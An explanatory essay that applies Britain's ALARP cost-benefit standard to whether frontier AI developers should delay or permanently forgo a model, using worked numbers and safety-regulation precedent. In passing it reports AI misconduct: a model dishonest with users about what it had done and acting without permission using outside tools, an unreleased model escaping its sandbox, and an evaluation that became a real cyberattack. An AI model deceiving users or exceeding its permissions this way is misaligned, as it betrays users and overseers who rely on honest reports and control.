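# Delaying a Frontier AI Model Until Safeguards Mature, or Forgoing It Permanently

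## How does delaying a frontier model differ from forgoing it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The companies that build such models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also build safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) orders safeguards by the level at which they act. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, or try to remove a harmful ability afterwards. They can also add monitoring and classifiers to the finished model. Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Security is also a safeguard, though the paper leaves it out of its review. A trained model is a very large set of numbers,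 called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing the model. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model under two names, and gives only vetted organisations access to the Mythos version. So a model that is too dangerous with this year's safeguards may be acceptable with next year's, which is the whole reason to consider waiting.

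Delaying a model means holding back its training, internal use or release for a set time, or until a stated condition is met, with the intention of proceeding afterwards. Forgoing it means deciding never to train or release it, with no condition that would reopen the decision. A delay's exit condition is the test result, date or decision that ends it.

### Where a developer can hold a model back

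The earliest point at which a developer can delay a model is before training. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Press accounts described the delay differently. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called it a training delay, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described it as a delayed release.

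The difference matters because the remaining risks are not the same. Before a model is trained, there are no weights to steal and no system to misuse. The remaining danger comes from existing models, at the same company and elsewhere. But a developer cannot test a model it has not trained, so it has to learn about the next one from smaller or older ones.

OpenAI stopped partway through training in August 2026. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Liu (刘晓洁, 2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy.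 Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI then resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to observe the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that holding back release is not enough to prevent harm. Liu recounts how a safety evaluation turned into a real cyberattack on an outside company. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) traces the August pause to an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

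After training a model, a developer can still wait before using it internally. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's promise that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The promise covers only that use, and because the weights already exist, they could be stolen during those 14 days. Outsiders know little about how companies make such decisions. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that some researchers suspect developers may largely lack internal rules for doing so.

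The last point at which a developer can delay a model is before release, which is what most people have in mind when they hear that a company has held a model back. Waiting here keeps the model from the general public, including anyone who would use it for cyberattacks or weapons. It does not by itself reduce the risk of theft, or of harm from the developer's own testing and use. Release can range from access for a few approved users to a service open to everyone. A company can later withdraw a model that it hosts, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight model, one whose parameters it has published, so its last chance to hold back an open-weight model is before release.

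### How a delay ends

Delaying a frontier model means holding it back until some condition is met, however long that takes. A ten-year hold with a stated test at the end is therefore still a delay. If nothing would lead a developer to revive a cancelled project, it has forgone the model from the day it cancels.

Some promises fall between delaying a model and forgoing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' safety policies, partly on whether a company will pause development until it has sufficient controls. The reviewers found that one policy committed to delaying deployment until risks had been mitigated. They found no statement of how strong the controls would have to be, and no threshold at which development itself would stop. A company with such a policy intends to wait, but outsiders could not tell when the wait should end.

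An explicit exit condition is usually a date or a body of evidence. Anthropic's 14-day period ends on a date that anyone who knows when training finished can calculate, whether or not the company has learned anything by then. OpenAI required evidence when it paused training of its most advanced models again in September 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story (Beaumont, 2026), reported that the company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic similarly tied general release of its strongest cyber capabilities to safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built.

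Making the end of a delay depend on evidence ties the wait to its purpose, which a date cannot do, but it leaves open who judges the evidence. Liu reports that after OpenAI's August pause, some commenters asked what proof outsiders would ever see that the company had met its own standard. Others suspected that a "safety pause" could become a convenient explanation for a disappointing training run.

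Anthropic's six-week delay has both a date and a condition. It is due to end in January, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, CyberScoop reported. The date guarantees a review, in which Anthropic itself decides what counts as satisfactory.

### One model, or a level of capability

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI was delaying the model, while Zeff (2026), *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company was scrapping it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. She said it was more often dishonest with users about what it had and had not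 done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Both descriptions are defensible because they refer to different things. OpenAI had forgone one model but delayed a level of capability, since Zeff reports that the company would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable still. Anthropic did much the same in April 2026, when it said in *Project Glasswing* that it had no plans to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to deploy models of that class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the first such release, with safeguards, less than three months later.

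Most of a frontier model's benefit and danger comes from its level of capability rather than its particular weights. If a developer drops one set of weights and trains a better-behaved successor, it loses the cost of a training run and some months of sales, and users get roughly the same abilities a little later. Giving up the capability means forgoing every use people would have found for it and avoiding every harm. The argument that abandonment sacrifices too much is therefore much stronger against giving up a capability than against dropping one model, and a company that announces it has "scrapped" a model may have given up fairly little.

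Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave up a level of capability in any of these cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law has a test for how much a person must give up to reduce a risk. It dates from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A section of underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and the Board argued that shoring it up would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to keep the roof and sides of such roads secure, and an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably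 practicable, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note by the legal charity CASCAIDr. Lord Justice Asquith said this meant weighing the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

Specialists now call the standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors to start by presuming that the precaution will be taken by the duty holder, the person or organisation legally responsible for the risk. Unlike in an ordinary balancing of costs and benefits, the duty holder must pay for the precaution even if the cost exceeds the benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. As extreme examples, HSE says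 £1 million is obviously too much to spend to save five workers from bruised knees, but obviously not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

Most cases fall between those two, and HSE has no formula for them, although some of its divisions use rules of thumb called disproportion factors. The greater the risk, the greater the disproportion a duty holder must accept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes using ALARP for frontier AI because ordinary risk assessment could never approve a model with even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, since the severity looks infinite. Under ALARP, the question is instead whether a further precaution is worth the sacrifice. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an infinite harm would also outweigh any sacrifice in Asquith's comparison.

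### The case for waiting, and what it assumes

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for a middle course. It said that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that slower progress would give risk prevention time to keep up. In the terms of *Edwards*, a developer that forgoes a level of capability sacrifices all its benefits, while one that delays sacrifices only the difference between having them now and having them later. The sacrifice might therefore be grossly disproportionate to the risk if the developer abandons the capability, but not if it delays.

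That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a delay may also reduce risk by less. Forgoing a model removes all of the risk that the model itself would have posed. A delay removes the risk during the wait, plus whatever the improved safeguards remove afterwards. If the safeguards are no better at the end, the developer has accepted the losses from waiting only to postpone the harm. A delay passes the test more easily than abandonment only if it still reduces risk enough to justify its smaller losses, and that depends on four assumptions.

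Treating a delay as only a postponement assumes that the model's benefits survive the wait. Amodei's essay contains a counterexample in his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A late cure does nothing for a patient in that position, so a delay permanently loses some of the benefits it appears to postpone.

The argument also depends on safeguards improving within the time allowed. Ziosi and colleagues report that current methods for removing a harmful ability from a model suppress it in most situations, but that determined users can easily restore it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

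If another developer releases an equally dangerous model during the delay, the public faces much the same risk and the cautious company has only lost time. Lifland considers this the weak point of a purely American slowdown, because the United States' lead over China is far shorter than the years he thinks safety requires. He proposes an early pause followed by an attempt at an international agreement. This is still a delay rather than a permanent halt, because development would resume, as slowly as possible, if the attempt failed.

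Finally, the delay has to end at the right time. If the exit condition is never met, the developer has forgone the model without deciding to, and gives up just as much as if it had. A delay can also end too early to achieve anything. Häggström, who wants developers to stop altogether, regards Anthropic's 14 days as almost worthless, and it is hard to see what a company could learn in two weeks that would make a dangerous model safe.

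## What does a delay cost, and which benefits are lost rather than postponed?

The cost of delay is the value people lose because a model's benefits arrive later or, as a result of the delay, never arrive. Regulators of heavy industry regularly face a similar cost, because installing a safety measure often requires temporarily shutting a plant. A company that wants to refuse the measure has a reason to count all the output it would have produced during the shutdown as lost, even if it will produce the same amount a few weeks later.

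### Deferred output and lost output

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (draft, July 2004) sets out what a company may count when it argues that a precaution costs too much. The company may count only costs it cannot recover. If a shutdown reduces the plant's lifetime production, the company may count the lost production in full. If the plant will make up the production later, the company may count only the "interest" on it, meaning the value lost by receiving the money later. It may add running costs during the shutdown and any extra running costs at the end of the plant's life.

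The treatment depends on what ends the plant's life. A month's shutdown adds a month at the end if the plant's life runs on operating time, as with a machine that wears out after a certain number of hours in use, but the month is lost if the plant must close on a fixed calendar date. HSE gives the example of an oil or gas field, where oil left in the ground while engineers work on the platform will still be there when they finish, so the operator is not allowed to count it as lost production.

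The deferral rule is less well documented than the rest of the checklist. In *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*, Rushton (2006), an HSE inspector addressing pipeline operators, referred them to the checklist on HSE's website and listed lost production among the costs they could count, but did not mention deferred production. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, still reasons in a similar way. Its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, reissued in October 2025, lets a power station count the profit it loses during an outage. If the station would have shut down anyway and the safety measure only lengthens the outage, it may count only the profit lost during the extra time.

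HSE has been reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors, so the wording may change. The reasoning should still hold, because an operator that counts oil as lost and later sells it has counted the same oil twice.

### What brings a model's life to an end

A frontier model earns money until customers move to something better. That date has little to do with how long the model has been on sale, so a delayed release leaves it less time to earn. Anthropic gave a restricted group of users Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By June, it was offering them Mythos 5, which it described as comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back until June, the model would have had almost no time to earn revenue.

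A model like that has a calendar-time life, so a developer that releases it three months late loses three months of sales. How much this matters is easiest to see with numbers. Take a model that would earn £10bn, after running costs, spread evenly over the year before its successor replaces it. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, compounded continuously, those earnings are worth £9.83bn on the planned release date:

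10 × (1 − e^(−0.035)) / 0.035 = 9.83

Forgoing the model costs the developer all of that. If the developer instead delays for three months and the successor arrives on its original date, it loses the first quarter's earnings:

10 × (1 − e^(−0.00875)) / 0.035 = 2.49

If the successor is also delayed by three months, the developer still gets a full year of sales, but three months later. This reduces the £9.83bn by 0.87%, or about £0.09bn.

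| What the developer does | When the successor arrives | Cost in this model's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Delays three months | Three months late | £0.09bn |
| Delays three months | One month late | £1.69bn |
| Delays three months | On time | £2.49bn |
| Forgoes the model | Makes no difference | £9.83bn |

The discount rate has little effect on the larger figures. At 10%, the £2.49bn becomes £2.47bn, while the £0.09bn becomes £0.23bn. Whether the end date moves matters much more, because it changes the cost of the same delay 29-fold.

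If the end date is fixed, a longer delay also brings the cost closer to that of forgoing the model. A six-month delay costs £4.96bn, and a full-year delay costs £9.83bn, exactly as much as forgoing the model.

The £0.09bn figure is too low for most real delays. It leaves out running costs, which HSE allows a company to count. If the developer pays £1bn for staff and data centres that it cannot use for anything else during the wait, the cost is £1.09bn. The figure also covers only one model, but developers sell a succession of them. If every later model slips by three months, the developer loses interest on the income from all of them. For a company that would earn £10bn a year indefinitely, that interest comes to £2.49bn, the same as losing a quarter's sales outright. Anthropic's decision to move the pre-training of its next model by six weeks could be this kind of delay if it also pushes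 back the models after it.

On the other hand, £2.49bn may be too high. HSE requires a company to subtract any savings, and customers who cannot buy the new model may keep buying the developer's older ones. If those sales recover £1bn, the delay costs £1.49bn. A company that is short of chips also loses less by holding back a model, because it can sell the same computing capacity to users of another. Anthropic, for example, expected so much demand for Claude Fable 5 in June that it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks, until it had the capacity to restore it.

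HSE also expects a company whose case relies heavily on lost production to show that it could not do the work during planned downtime. Similarly, a month of testing that a developer would have done anyway does not count as part of the delay.

### Whose losses count

All of these figures are the developer's own losses. Under the HSE checklist, a duty holder may count only the costs it incurs itself, not costs to others, such as members of the public. Rushton repeated the rule in 2006, and ONR likewise excludes sacrifices outside the duty holder's own undertaking. If a hospital waits three months for a better diagnostic tool, the developer cannot use the hospital's loss to argue against the delay.

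A developer's lost sales are a poor measure of what everyone else loses. A customer who would have paid £100 for work worth £500 loses £400 that the developer's lost sales don't include. But if the customer can buy a nearly identical model from a rival, the customer loses almost nothing while the developer loses the whole sale. The mismatch is greatest for an open-weight model that its developer gives away. The developer might earn so little from it that, by HSE's rule, forgoing the model would cost almost nothing, however many people would have used it.

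There are still good reasons to keep the rule for AI. The people a model might harm are often not the people who would gain from it, and they have not agreed to take that risk for others' benefit. If developers could count everybody's gains, they would be weighing their own forecasts of future cures against other people's safety. Forecasts of advanced AI's benefits have no obvious upper limit, so a sufficiently optimistic developer could justify rejecting any safeguard that delayed release by even a week.

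The government can consider public benefits even if a developer leaves them out of its calculation. ONR regards matters such as decarbonisation and "keeping the lights on" as beyond its authority and its ability to judge. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a review of how Britain regulates nuclear power, estimates that one of the reactors at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, which would also benefit people's health. According to the review, regulators cannot take these benefits into account in individual decisions, but the government should when it decides how much nuclear risk people ought to tolerate. A government could make the same kind of decision about frontier AI and leave developers to work out only what each precaution would cost them.

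HSE's rule applies to only one side of the comparison, because a company assessing what a precaution achieves has to count the reduction in risk to its workers, the public and the wider community. A frontier developer would therefore be comparing a risk to everyone with a loss to itself. In a coal mine the difference was probably modest, since customers could usually buy coal from another pit. If a model is well ahead of its rivals, users might lose far more than the developer does, and the test would then favour delaying or forgoing the model more strongly than the facts justify.

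Nuclear regulation in the UK also shows what can happen when decision-makers aren't responsible for what the public loses through delay. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that the sector often neglects the risks of doing nothing, and that the government had not made clear how much risk was tolerable, which left regulators to decide. An interim report had already concluded that decision-makers gave too little weight to the indirect costs of regulatory delay, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce publishes Interim Report on UK nuclear regulatory system*. The government responded in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation*. Ministers will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, by the law firm Reed Smith.

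HSE's rule seems better suited to a developer than to a government, because a developer has an obvious interest in exaggerating what the world would lose by waiting. A government deciding whether to order a delay has less reason to exaggerate, and if it ignored the losses to patients and users, it could order a delay that did more harm than good.

There may be a way to count some of these losses without changing the rule. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, covers precautions that move a risk from one group of people to another. For example, storing a dangerous substance in drums instead of a large tank protects a company's neighbours but endangers the workers who change the drums. Inspectors had to subtract the added risk, as far as the company controlled it, from the precaution's safety benefit. Pipeline operators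 still work on a similar principle. Their trade association's guide, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), cites Irish guidance that a company should balance the risk a precaution removes against any risk it creates.

This would help most where a developer withdraws a model that people already depend on. If a security team has built its defences around a model, withdrawing it exposes the team's users to a new danger. It is harder to say the same of a patient whose disease a new model might one day have helped to cure, because the delay leaves the patient in the same danger as before. The developer has not really transferred a risk to anyone.

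The classification matters because HSE subtracts transferred risks from safety benefits, then multiplies the result by a disproportion factor before comparing it with costs. A death the delay causes therefore counts as much as one it prevents. If a delay is expected to prevent ten deaths and cause four, its safety benefit is six. If it is expected to cause twelve, it has no safety benefit to multiply, and ALARP gives no reason to wait.

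### Money later and lives later

Discounting also favours precautions. The Treasury recommends that public bodies discount both costs and benefits at 3.5% a year. HSE assumes, however, that the value people place on health and safety rises by about 2% a year as their living standards improve. This offsets part of the discount, leaving an effective rate of 1.5% for the benefit of preventing a death. Under the HSE checklist, a duty holder should discount future costs by at least 3.5% and health benefits by no more than 1.5%.

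Discounting costs and prevented deaths at different rates makes a trivial difference over three months but a large one over twenty years. A £100m cost twenty years from now counts as about £50m today, while £100m worth of deaths prevented twenty years from now counts as about £74m.

The gap matters much more for forgoing a capability than for a short delay. A developer that gives up a capability permanently loses profits over decades, and the calculation discounts those profits faster than the deaths prevented. HSE also calls periods of more than 50 years problematic, and advises caution if a precaution fails the test only because the analysis covers such a long period. So a developer would have trouble rebutting the case for forgoing a model by adding up a century of lost profits.

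If a government counts the lives that the model would have saved, it should discount them at 1.5%, the same rate as for the lives that a safeguard saves, because both are health benefits.

### Lives lost during a delay

A delay only postpones some benefits. Stripe, a payments company that tested Fable 5 before its release, told Anthropic that the model had migrated a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. If Fable 5 had come out three months later, Stripe could have done the same job then and would have lost only three months' use of the improved code.

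A patient like Amodei's father cannot wait in the same way. If a treatment that would save 1,000 people a year arrived three months late, about 250 people would die whom it could have saved. An analyst who treated a year's rescues as deferred output, and charged 1.5% annual interest for the delay, would put the loss at about four lives.

It is just as easy to exaggerate the harm of a delay. A new model might help researchers find a treatment sooner, but they can keep working with the best model they already have while they wait, so the delay loses only the difference in progress between the two. A common argument instead multiplies the number of people who die of disease each day by the length of the delay. Deaths during the wait also matter in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligent AI, but the simple multiplication assumes that the new model would save all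 those people from the day of its release and that nobody could save any of them without it.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the answers can differ. A disease kills 1,000 people a day, and a developer delays a new model by 90 days. Simple multiplication gives 90,000 deaths. But suppose a research team wants to design a drug for the disease, which would take 150 days with the best existing model or 30 days with the new one. The team starts with the old model and finishes 60% of the work during the delay, then switches to the new model and completes the rest in 12 days. It finishes on day 102 instead of day 30, so the 90-day delay holds up the drug by 72 days.

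Most drug projects fail, and few drugs save everyone. If this one has a 10% chance of success and would save 200 of the 1,000 people who die each day, the expected loss is 72 × 200 × 0.1, or 1,440 lives. That is less than 2% of the original figure. The loss could be smaller still if the team had to wait for a place in a clinical trial anyway, since finishing the design sooner would then help nobody. It would be larger if the delay affected many such teams.

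Even the corrected number is a serious loss. UKOPA values preventing one death at a minimum of about £2.5m in 2025 prices. At that value, 1,440 lives are worth £3.6bn before discounting, more than the £2.49bn that the developer lost in the earlier example. HSE's rules would exclude these lives from the calculation unless they counted as a transferred risk.

Evidence that current models speed up medical research comes largely from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had helped its protein design experts do parts of drug design about ten times faster. In one study, the model chose where on a protein a drug should bind, ran the design tools and recovered from its own failures without human help. It produced strong candidates for nine of 14 proteins, which the company was still investigating. These results are impressive, but they come from an early stage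 of drug development, and a tenfold gain in a step that takes a few months does little to shorten the years of trials that follow.

Much of this evidence also makes the wrong comparison for judging a delay. Matching or beating skilled human operators shows that a model is useful, but researchers who had to wait for Mythos 5 would still have had Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. In one blind test against Opus-class models, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses about 80% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but it is much harder to say how many months it would save researchers or how many patients would live as a result.

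### Letting some people in early

A developer can avoid some of the losses from a delay by withholding a model from only some people. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to Opus 4.8 instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest users got essentially the full performance of Mythos 5, so most customers did not have to wait. Those who did were concentrated in the fields where the model was most dangerous, which are also fields where it could do a great deal of good. For example, one test in the June report measured how well models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, an ability that someone designing a dangerous virus could also use.

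Anthropic gave the defenders and infrastructure companies in its Project Glasswing access to Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Restricted access is especially valuable in cybersecurity because a few organisations maintain software that millions of people use, so their fixes protect people who have never had access to the model. Defenders who find a flaw before attackers have a comparable model can fix it in time, but if they find it six months later, the attack may already have happened. Withholding a model from everyone, including defenders, may therefore destroy much of its defensive value.

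Medical research is harder to cover in this way because useful discoveries could come from any of thousands of laboratories. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, starting with a small number of people from a variety of organisations. In the example of the 90-day delay, a team admitted to such a programme on the first day would avoid the 72-day loss that other teams would face. If the programme admitted one in ten equally promising teams, nine-tenths of the expected deaths would remain. A developer could prevent more of these deaths by choosing the teams most likely to succeed, but it would have to identify them in advance, and each added team would be another place where someone could misuse the model.

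## Can a delay pass the ALARP test when permanent abandonment fails it?

A precaution passes the ALARP test if the law would require the duty holder to take it, and fails otherwise. A developer may always do more than the test requires, so it can forgo a model even if forgoing it fails the test.

It is unclear whether British law already applies this test to AI models. According to ONR, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer in Great Britain to protect its staff, and everyone else, so far as is reasonably practicable. That duty seems broad enough to cover an AI company with British employees, but no court seems to have ruled on the release of a model.

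Little has been published on ALARP and AI, and much of it concerns decisions other than whether to delay or forgo a frontier model. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended ALARP for high-risk AI systems in place of the European Commission's draft requirement that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) is about organisations that want to use a neural network or another opaque model in safety-critical work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* comes closest, since it applies ALARP to the decision to deploy a frontier model.

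### The calculation

An example in HSE's 2004 checklist shows the basic method. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE puts a money value on the deaths and injuries, multiplies it by the chance of an explosion over the plant's life, and gets an expected harm of £8,200. It then multiplies that by a disproportion factor of 10 because the consequences would be so severe. The company might have to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate the risk.

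The developer of a frontier model first has to list its options. ONR expects duty holders to begin with the safest option and to consider partial measures and combinations. If only the model's own risk matters, the safest option is to forgo it, followed by delaying it and then releasing it now.

In the earlier example, forgoing a model that would earn £10bn costs the developer £9.83bn. Delaying it for three months costs £2.49bn, or £0.09bn if its successor is also delayed and the sales are only deferred. Suppose that releasing the model today carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £500bn of harm, however long it stays on sale. At £2.5m per death, that harm is equivalent to 200,000 deaths. Three months of work on safeguards would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000.

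The expected harm is £0.5bn if the developer releases the model now, £0.1bn if it delays and nothing if it forgoes the model. At a disproportion factor of 10, the risk removed is worth:

Delaying: (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = £4bn, against a cost of £2.49bn

Forgoing: 0.5 × 10 = £5bn, against a cost of £9.83bn

The developer must delay the model but does not have to forgo it. Even the £5bn overstates the case for forgoing, because £4bn of it comes from risk that a delay would remove at about a quarter of the cost. It is better to compare forgoing with delaying, since forgoing removes only the last £0.1bn of expected harm, worth £1bn at a factor of 10, and costs an extra £7.34bn.

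The delay passes the test only because the safeguards improve so much. To justify a cost of £2.49bn, the safeguards have to cut the risk roughly in half, to about 1 in 2,000. If they cut it only to 1 in 1,250, the delay is worth only £1bn and the developer can refuse it. Poor progress on safeguards also strengthens the case for forgoing the model, because forgoing it would then remove more risk.

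Partial measures can also change the result. Suppose the developer could release the model now with classifiers that block its most dangerous uses, cutting the risk to 1 in 4,000 at a cost of £0.5bn in lost sales. The developer would have to do at least this, because the risk removed is worth £3.75bn. A full three-month delay would then add only £0.25bn of benefit and cost another £1.99bn, so the developer could refuse it. A company that leaves a good partial measure out of its comparison will overestimate the case for delay.

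### How large the disproportion factor should be

The usual factors come from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high. HSE still cites these figures in place of a formula, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account.

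A frontier model mostly endangers the public, so the relevant factor is between 2 and 10. The severity of the harm supports a factor near the top of that range. HSE's withdrawn guidance on hazardous installations used a factor of at least 10 for risks on the edge of being unacceptable, although the 2004 checklist called anything above 10 unlikely.

The table shows how the result depends on the factor and the size of the risk, assuming the successor arrives on time. Each entry in the two middle columns gives the value of the risk removed, multiplied by the factor, followed by the cost.

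| Risk now, and after the delay | Factor | Delaying instead of releasing now | Forgoing instead of delaying | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 5,000 | 10 | £4bn against £2.49bn | £1bn against £7.34bn | Delay |
| 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 5,000 | 3 | £1.2bn against £2.49bn | £0.3bn against £7.34bn | Neither |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 500 | 10 | £40bn against £2.49bn | £10bn against £7.34bn | Forgo |
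| 1 in 100, then 1 in 500 | 3 | £12bn against £2.49bn | £3bn against £7.34bn | Delay |

At a factor of 3 and the lower risks, the developer can refuse a delay that costs £2.49bn but not one that costs £0.09bn, so the result depends on whether the delay loses sales or only defers them.

If both risks are ten times higher and the factor is 10, the developer has to forgo the model, even if the alternative is a delay that removes four-fifths of the risk. The arithmetic therefore tends to favour delay, but it can require abandonment.

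A longer delay might still be better than forgoing the model in that case. If six months of work brought the risk down from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000, the second three months would remove risk worth £9bn at a cost of about £2.47bn. Forgoing the model would then add £1bn of benefit at a further cost of £4.87bn, and would fail the test. A developer should therefore check whether a longer delay would be enough before concluding that it must forgo a model.

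HSE has not always compared options step by step. In guidance it has since withdrawn, it told inspectors to measure every option against the same baseline, and not to accept a less protective option because it was much cheaper. The choice of method changes the result in the last row of the table. Forgoing the model passes when compared with releasing it now, because it removes risk worth £15bn for £9.83bn, but it fails when compared with a delay. The step-by-step method seems to be a better measure of what the extra money buys, because the single-baseline method credits forgoing the model with safety that the developer could have had for much less money by delaying.

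The gross disproportion factor may not last. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), one of the UK Supreme Court judges called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce took up the point and recommended asking simply whether a measure is proportionate, given the level of risk. The UK government planned to consult on a legal definition by summer 2026 and settle it by the end of the year. But *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that some promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

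The reform covers only the nuclear industry, but a similar change for AI would widen the gap between delaying and forgoing. If "proportionate" meant a factor of 1, a delay that cut the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500 would still pass, because its £4bn benefit would exceed its £2.49bn cost. Forgoing the model would fail by either method of comparison. At the lower risks, the developer would have to delay only if its sales were deferred.

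### Risks that no cost can justify

These calculations all assume that the risk is low enough to trade against money. HSE (1988) developed its framework for deciding this after the Sizewell B inquiry report recommended publishing guidelines on tolerable risk. The framework divides risks into three regions. People accept risks in the lowest region as part of ordinary life. In the middle region, they will tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided the duty holder has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. Risks in the top region are intolerable, and a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify them.

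ONR treats tolerability and the ALARP duty as separate questions, because an operator may take every reasonably practicable precaution and still be left with an unacceptable risk. If ONR judges the risk from an ageing nuclear facility intolerable, it expects the operator to stop running it unless there is no safer alternative. That exception would rarely help the developer of an unreleased model, who can usually keep it unreleased. The exception might matter more to a developer deciding whether to withdraw a model that security teams already rely on.

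In the intolerable region, the developer has to delay release until the risk is low enough, even if the sacrifice far outweighs the reduction in risk. If the safeguards never become good enough, it can never release the model. Once the risk falls into the middle region, the developer still has to work out whether a further delay would be reasonably practicable.

Britain has no agreed boundary for frontier AI, but HSE has suggested one for industrial accidents. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which extended the tolerability framework beyond nuclear power, HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the £500bn of harm in the example consisted of deaths, releasing the model now would carry five times that limit over its year on sale. A three-month delay would bring the risk exactly to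 the limit.

A disaster that killed 200,000 people would presumably require a stricter boundary than one that killed 50, so the model might be too dangerous to release even after the delay that the earlier calculation supported. At a risk of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 500, it would be too dangerous, and the comparison of costs would not matter until the safeguards had improved much further.

The boundaries may also change. ONR (2026) is revising the risk levels it uses to direct inspectors' attention, and in July was still waiting for a government panel's findings on tolerability. HSE is also republishing its framework but does not intend to change the principles.

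### Closing a factory for one night

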